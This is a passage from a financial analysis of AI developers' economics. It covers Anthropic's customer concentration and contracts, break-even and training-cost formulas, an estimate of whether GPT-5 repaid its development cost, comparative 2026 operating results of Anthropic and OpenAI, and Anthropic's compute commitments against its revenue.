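The five largest accounts are still big enough to influence prices. Together they bring in a quarter of nine months' revenue, or $8.3 billion, an average of nearly $1.7 billion each. If one of them seriously threatened to leave, Anthropic would gain by offering it a 20% discount, as long as the discounted price still covered the serving cost by a wide margin. The same discount would reduce Anthropic's profit if the customer had no intention of leaving.

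Below the top five, revenue is more widely spread. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and together they provided 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Around 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. A developer can lose many customers of that size without much harm, unless they all leave for the same reason, such as a better model from a competitor.

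Anthropic still relies heavily on cloud partners for sales. Amazon's and Google's clouds handled 47% of its sales in 2025, and cloud partners handled 48% in the first nine months of 2026. These partners bring in business customers with little effort from Anthropic, but they also sell competing models. A Google Cloud customer can choose Google's own Gemini instead of Claude, so Anthropic may find it harder to keep that customer than one it serves directly.

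### Contract terms

Contracts do little to keep customers from leaving. Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments, and that customers can reduce their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. The company has tried to change this by offering large customers lower token prices if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with minimum spending levels.

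Such a discount gives up margin to raise retention. Suppose a customer spends $100 a year and costs $20 to serve. A 10% discount reduces the yearly gross profit from $80 to $70, so a two-year contract brings in $140. Without the contract, Anthropic would expect $80 in the first year and $80 multiplied by the chance that the customer stays for the second. The contract is more profitable if that chance is below 75%, so offering the discount to a customer who is almost certain to stay wastes money. The contract is more attractive when market prices are falling, because the customer would probably have asked for a lower price in the second year anyway.

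So far, these contracts cover only a small part of the business. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to Sacra, or about 11 weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace. In June it had $10.8 billion, or about 12 weeks of sales at the second quarter's pace. Contracted revenue grew by 28% while quarterly revenue grew by 47%. Customers may be reluctant to commit because they expect token prices to fall or better models to appear.

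These terms are a reason to prefer concessions that pay back quickly. If customers leave, Anthropic would lose a limited amount on a launch discount that lasts a few weeks, or on capacity it can give up on 90 days' notice. It could lose much more on capacity it has to pay for over many years, since most of these customers have committed to only a few months of spending, if any.

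## Judging whether gross margin will turn into profit

A developer makes an operating profit when its gross profit exceeds everything else it spends on running the business, which is mostly training and research. The revenue it needs to break even is:

revenue needed = (training, research and overhead) ÷ gross margin

With $30 billion of such costs, a developer with a 60% gross margin needs $50 billion of revenue to break even, and one with a 40% margin needs $75 billion. The same drop in margin raises the revenue needed by more when the margin is already low. A fall from 60% to 50% adds $10 billion, while a fall from 40% to 30% adds $25 billion.

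### When training costs grow with revenue

The rule assumes that the $30 billion stays the same as the company grows, but developers usually spend more on training as their revenue rises. Suppose the $30 billion consists of $20 billion for training and $10 billion for everything else. If the developer always spends a fixed share of its revenue on training, the rule becomes:

revenue needed = other costs ÷ (gross margin − training's share of revenue)

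| Gross margin | Revenue needed if training stays at $20 billion | Revenue needed if training takes 40% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 55% | $55 billion | $67 billion |
| 50% | $60 billion | $100 billion |
| 45% | $67 billion | $200 billion |
| 40% | $75 billion | No amount is enough |

At a 60% margin, the developer breaks even at $50 billion of revenue whether its training costs stay fixed or grow with revenue, but further growth adds much less profit if they grow. At $100 billion of revenue, it would earn $30 billion with fixed training costs and $10 billion with growing ones.

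Fast growth can also cause losses by itself, because a developer pays for next year's model out of this year's revenue. Suppose a developer has a gross margin of 60%, spends 20% of revenue on overhead, and sets its training budget at 20% of the revenue it expects next year.

| Expected revenue next year | Training as a share of this year's revenue | Operating margin this year |
|---|---|---|
| Three times this year's | 60% | −20% |
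| Twice this year's | 40% | 0% |
| The same | 20% | 20% |

A developer can therefore be a sound business and still lose money in a year of rapid growth. But it has to forecast revenue well, because if it sets its training budget expecting revenue to triple and that doesn't happen, it can't recover what it spent.

### The argument that each model is profitable

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both use a version of this reasoning to explain their companies' losses. As Sevilla and colleagues summarise it, each model earns enough to pay for its own development, but the company spends more than that surplus on developing the next one.

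In this invented example, each model costs three times as much as the last and earns twice its cost in gross profit the following year.

| Year | Gross profit from the current model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
| 3 | $6 billion | $9 billion | −$3 billion |
| 4 | $18 billion | $27 billion | −$9 billion |

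Every model doubles its money, and the company's losses still grow. The result in any year after the first is:

company's result = cost of the current model × (gross profit per dollar of training − growth factor of training costs)

In year 4 that is $9 billion × (2 − 3) = −$9 billion. If the company instead spent $9 billion on the next model, the same as on the current one, it would make a profit of $9 billion.

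The argument that gross margin will turn into profit depends on how much gross profit a model earns per dollar of training and how long customers keep using it. Developers publish neither number. If a model would earn twice its training cost in gross profit over a year, but a rival's release cuts its useful life to six months, it earns back only that cost. Slower growth in training costs would then bring the company to break-even at best.

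### Whether GPT-5 repaid its research cost

Sevilla and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-5, which was OpenAI's main model from August 7 to December 11, 2025. In March 2026 they revised their study, raising the estimate of inference costs and no longer counting the cost of free users' computing as sales and marketing. The January version therefore shows a higher gross margin.

OpenAI's revenue and costs are available only for the whole company, so the study covers everything OpenAI sold in those four months, including older models. The study estimates revenue from a growth curve between July, when OpenAI first earned more than $1 billion in a month, and December, when it earned about $1.7 billion.

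| Item | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1 billion | Monthly growth from July to December |
| Inference | $4.3 billion | The period's share of the year's inference for paying and free users, plus other computing costs |
| Staff | $1.2 billion | 40% of pay, including stock |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion | 2024 spending, scaled up with revenue |
| Legal, offices and administration | $0.2 billion | 2024 spending, scaled up |
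| Result before research | −$0.1 billion | |

The gross margin was about 30%, with a 90% range of 25–45% when the researchers varied their assumptions. The operating margin before research was about −5%, with a range of −30% to 10%. Both margins exclude OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which would have reduced profit by about $1.2 billion.

The operating margin depends heavily on the share of staff pay attributed to running the models. Sevilla and colleagues chose 40% because inference uses roughly that share of OpenAI's computing, but they acknowledge that staff may not divide the same way. At 20%, the operating margin would be about 8%, and at 60% it would be about −11%. The gross margin is the more reliable result because it does not depend on this choice.

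To estimate what GPT-5 cost to develop, the study counts OpenAI's research and development spending between the release of its o3 model in April 2025 and the release of GPT-5 in August. That comes to about $5 billion, out of roughly $15 billion for the year. Gross profit over GPT-5's four months was about $2 billion, or 40% of the cost. The time a model needs to repay its development is:

payback time = development cost ÷ monthly gross profit

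At $0.5 billion a month, GPT-5 needed ten months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

The $5 billion estimate of GPT-5's development cost could be too high because it includes research that will help later models, or too low because it leaves out earlier work on reasoning models that probably helped GPT-5. Using OpenAI's audited accounts makes little difference. They show more research spending ($19.18 billion for 2025) and a higher gross margin (43%), which would put gross profit at $2.6 billion, or 39% of a development cost of about $6.7 billion.

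Free use explains only part of the shortfall. If OpenAI had served no free users and kept the same revenue, its gross profit would have been about $3.7 billion, still well short of $5 billion. To repay the $5 billion in four months, OpenAI would have needed a gross margin of about 83%.

Selling the models for longer would have helped more. Sevilla and colleagues also extended the calculation to GPT-5.2, which replaced GPT-5.1 in December. By early March 2026, the three versions had earned about $4 billion of gross profit, which covered up to 57% of the more than $7 billion spent on development. The researchers thought three more months might be enough to break even.

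GPT-5 is therefore evidence against the claim that every model pays for itself, at least in the few months before it is replaced. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which has far fewer free users and reported a gross margin of 85% for the first half of 2026.

### Whether a developer can slow its training

Even if every model did pay for itself, the profit would be hard to collect. A developer that stopped training would save the cost of the next model but lose customers once competitors released better ones, as Amodei has said. Training the next model is then a cost of keeping existing revenue, like replacing worn-out machinery. Sevilla and colleagues similarly describe leading models as infrastructure that loses its value very quickly. On this view, the company's real result in the invented example is the loss in each row, not the hypothetical profit per model.

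A developer can become profitable while still training new models if its training costs grow more slowly than its gross profit. That will probably happen at some point, because no company can triple its training budget indefinitely. But one developer can't safely slow its spending alone if its competitors still have money to spend. Profit may therefore depend on when investors become less willing to fund the weaker companies.

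Sevilla and colleagues give several reasons why the economics could improve. Businesses may switch models less often than consumers do, a few surviving developers could have more control over prices, and sales and marketing costs usually grow more slowly than revenue. They also point to Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. OpenAI's adjusted operating losses were about $21 billion in the second and third quarters of 2026 alone, so its investors must be willing to fund much larger losses.

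Anthropic's second quarter of 2026 shows that a leading developer can make an operating profit while still training new models. However, its revenue grew 144% that quarter, and it was short of computing capacity. Some of the profit may have come about because the company could not buy chips as fast as its sales grew.

### Operating results in 2026

Anthropic's and OpenAI's latest results are far apart. Anthropic's figures come from Nolan. Dina reports OpenAI's figures, which come from documents that The Wall Street Journal saw.

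| | Anthropic, second quarter | Anthropic, third quarter | OpenAI, second quarter | OpenAI, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million | −$567 million | Not published | Not published |
| Adjusted operating result | About $2.2 billion | About $2.5 billion | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

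Anthropic's adjusted figures exclude stock-based pay and charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. The donation charges were $2.0 billion in the third quarter and used no cash, according to Rijo. The remaining adjustment of about $1.1 billion should be mostly stock-based pay.

An analyst can accept one adjustment without the other. Stock-based pay uses no cash, but it is a regular cost of employing people, and shareholders bear it because their stake in the company shrinks. The donation charges are less clearly part of running the business. Adding back only these gives a third-quarter operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue.

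OpenAI's adjusted loss also excludes stock-based pay, which rose to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the Journal's report. Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion, or 135% of revenue. The companies account for partner sales differently, but this affects only the percentages, not the profit or loss in dollars, so it can't explain a gap this large.

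OpenAI's margin improved by 41 percentage points between the quarters, but its loss grew. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion and adjusted costs by about $4.1 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with $1.24 of extra cost. If that continued, the margin would improve towards −24% but never reach zero. At Anthropic, each extra dollar of revenue came with roughly 94 cents of extra adjusted cost, so growth added slightly to adjusted profit.

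The break-even rule shows how far each company was from an operating profit in the latest period for which both its cost of revenue and its total costs are available:

| | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Gross margin | 85% | 43% |
| Training, research and overhead | $14.6 billion | $26.5 billion |
| Revenue needed to break even | $17.1 billion | $62 billion |
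| Revenue needed as a multiple of actual revenue | 1.05 | 4.8 |

Gross margin accounts for only part of the difference. With an 85% margin and the same other costs, OpenAI would still have needed about $31 billion of revenue to break even, 2.4 times its actual revenue. Anthropic's figure is probably a little low, because some of its other costs, such as fees to cloud partners, may rise with sales.

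OpenAI has grown a great deal since 2025, but its costs have also grown. It told investors that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any stock-market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). For now, OpenAI depends on such funding to keep operating at this level.

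### Why Anthropic's net loss was so much larger

Anthropic's net loss was $66.3 billion in the second quarter and $23.3 billion in the third, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). The second-quarter loss came despite an operating profit.

Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. Anthropic records these notes as debt at their current value. When its shares become more valuable, the notes do too, and the company records the increase as a loss. If investors lend a company $1 billion through notes that convert into shares worth $1 billion at the time, and those shares rise to $4 billion, the company records a $3 billion loss, even though it has not paid anyone and its business has probably improved.

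The notes matter to shareholders because converting them gives other investors part of the company. But they are very weak evidence of whether customers pay enough to cover Anthropic's costs. Mowshowitz considers the notes already converted in practice, so losses of this kind should not continue for long.

OpenAI's accounts have a similar gap. Cape Fear Advisors notes that its net loss for 2025 was $60.4 billion, compared with an operating loss of $20.92 billion. According to Sevilla and colleagues, changes in the value of investors' conversion rights reportedly made up half of its net loss in the first six months of that year.

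Cash flow is a better check on whether a company can pay its bills. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million but took in $3.93 billion of cash from its operations, by Tully's figures. It spent $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, leaving about $3.45 billion. Part of the difference between the operating loss and the cash flow comes from stock-based pay and donation charges, which lower operating profit without using cash. Most of the company's large computing contracts had not yet started, so these figures are a weak guide to later years.

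### Testing Anthropic's commitments against its revenue

Anthropic has committed to about $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic gave the figure in a November 10 amendment to its prospectus, raising it from the $895.4 billion it gave a week earlier. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, up from $69.8 billion in the earlier version. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

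Anthropic can avoid some of this spending. About $213.8 billion of the earlier total is under contracts it can end or depends on conditions that must be met first, such as a supplier raising the money to build a data centre. But it must make minimum payments of about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft for cloud capacity, even if it does not use that capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so a construction delay would also delay the payments.

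The total also excludes an estimated $150–175 billion in computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

A simple cash forecast starts from third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. Anthropic's adjusted costs other than computing were about 27% of revenue that quarter, and the forecast keeps them at that share. It also assumes that each dollar of computing continues to support $1.72 of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, and that Anthropic buys any computing it needs beyond its contracts at the same average cost. The forecast leaves out taxes and interest.

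| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue over 12 months | Computing needed | Computing paid for | Cash left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $67.8 billion | $39.4 billion | $70.7 billion | −$21.2 billion |
| 10% | $86.6 billion | $50.3 billion | $70.7 billion | −$7.5 billion |
| 23% | $116.9 billion | $68.0 billion | $70.7 billion | $14.6 billion |
| 47% | $194.6 billion | $113.1 billion | $113.1 billion | $28.9 billion |

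The 47% is the growth between the second and third quarters, and 23% is the increase in annualised revenue between July and October, using Sacra's estimates. The first year's payments are about right for growth at that slower pace. If revenue stays flat, Anthropic pays for about $31 billion of computing it doesn't need. Its revenue would need to grow about 15% a quarter to cover its costs for the year.

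A shortfall of $21 billion would not threaten Anthropic within a year. The company had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its share sale has since raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and trading began on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders were also selling some shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from two days before trading began, gives the company's planned share of the sale as 97%. At that proportion, Anthropic received about $79 billion before fees, which would bring its available funds to roughly $225 billion.

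The commitments up to the end of 2030 are a harder test. Using the same assumptions about other costs:

| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue, October 2026 to December 2030 | Left after other costs | Committed spending | Cash left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $288 billion | $210 billion | $452 billion | −$241 billion |
| 5% | $460 billion | $336 billion | $452 billion | −$116 billion |
| 10% | $756 billion | $552 billion | $452 billion | $101 billion |

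If its revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would use up its $225 billion shortly before the end of 2030, unless it cancelled contracts, cut other costs or raised more money. If revenue grew 5% a quarter (about 22% a year), the company would use roughly half of that money. At 10% a quarter (46% a year), it could pay for the computing from its own sales.

At $1.72 of revenue per dollar of computing, $452 billion of computing supports about $777 billion of revenue. That is close to what Anthropic would bring in if its revenue grew 10% a quarter, so the contracts seem sized for much slower growth than it has had so far. This fits Amodei's statement that the company plans its computing around a low-growth scenario. If revenue grew much faster, Anthropic would need to buy more capacity, and the existing contracts would be a fairly small part of its costs.

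The forecast is most sensitive to prices. If competition forced Anthropic to cut prices by 20% and customers didn't use more, revenue in the 10% case would fall to about $605 billion. With other costs still at 27% of revenue, the surplus of $101 billion would become a shortfall of about $10 billion. According to Kahn, the underlying weakness is that Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing for years, while many of its customers can leave with little notice.

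Anthropic could also rent unused capacity to other companies. That would help if only Anthropic's sales had slowed, but a fall in demand for AI as a whole would probably lower the rent it could charge.

### An application company with no training bill

The same rule applies to an application company, but its gross profit mainly has to cover staff and marketing. With $10 million of these costs, the invented company with a gross margin of 38% needs about $26 million of revenue to break even. At 60% it needs about $17 million, and at 25%, $40 million. If the margin is negative, as Cursor's was while its sales grew rapidly, no amount of revenue is enough.

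A company with a low gross margin can still become profitable if it has few employees. At the averages in Bessemer's survey, the fastest-growing startups make about $280,000 of gross profit per employee a year, while the steadier ones make about $98,000 despite their much higher margins. If they pay ordinary technology salaries, the fastest growers might therefore break even, but the steadier companies probably would not yet. This does not apply to the fast growers whose margins were negative.

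An application company that decides to train its own model takes on a smaller version of the developer's problem. The extra gross margin it needs is:

increase in gross margin needed = yearly training cost ÷ yearly revenue

A company with $200 million of revenue that spends $20 million a year on training has to raise its gross margin by 10 percentage points to keep the same operating profit. With $40 million of revenue, it would have to raise its margin by 50 points, so it would almost certainly do better to keep buying from a developer.
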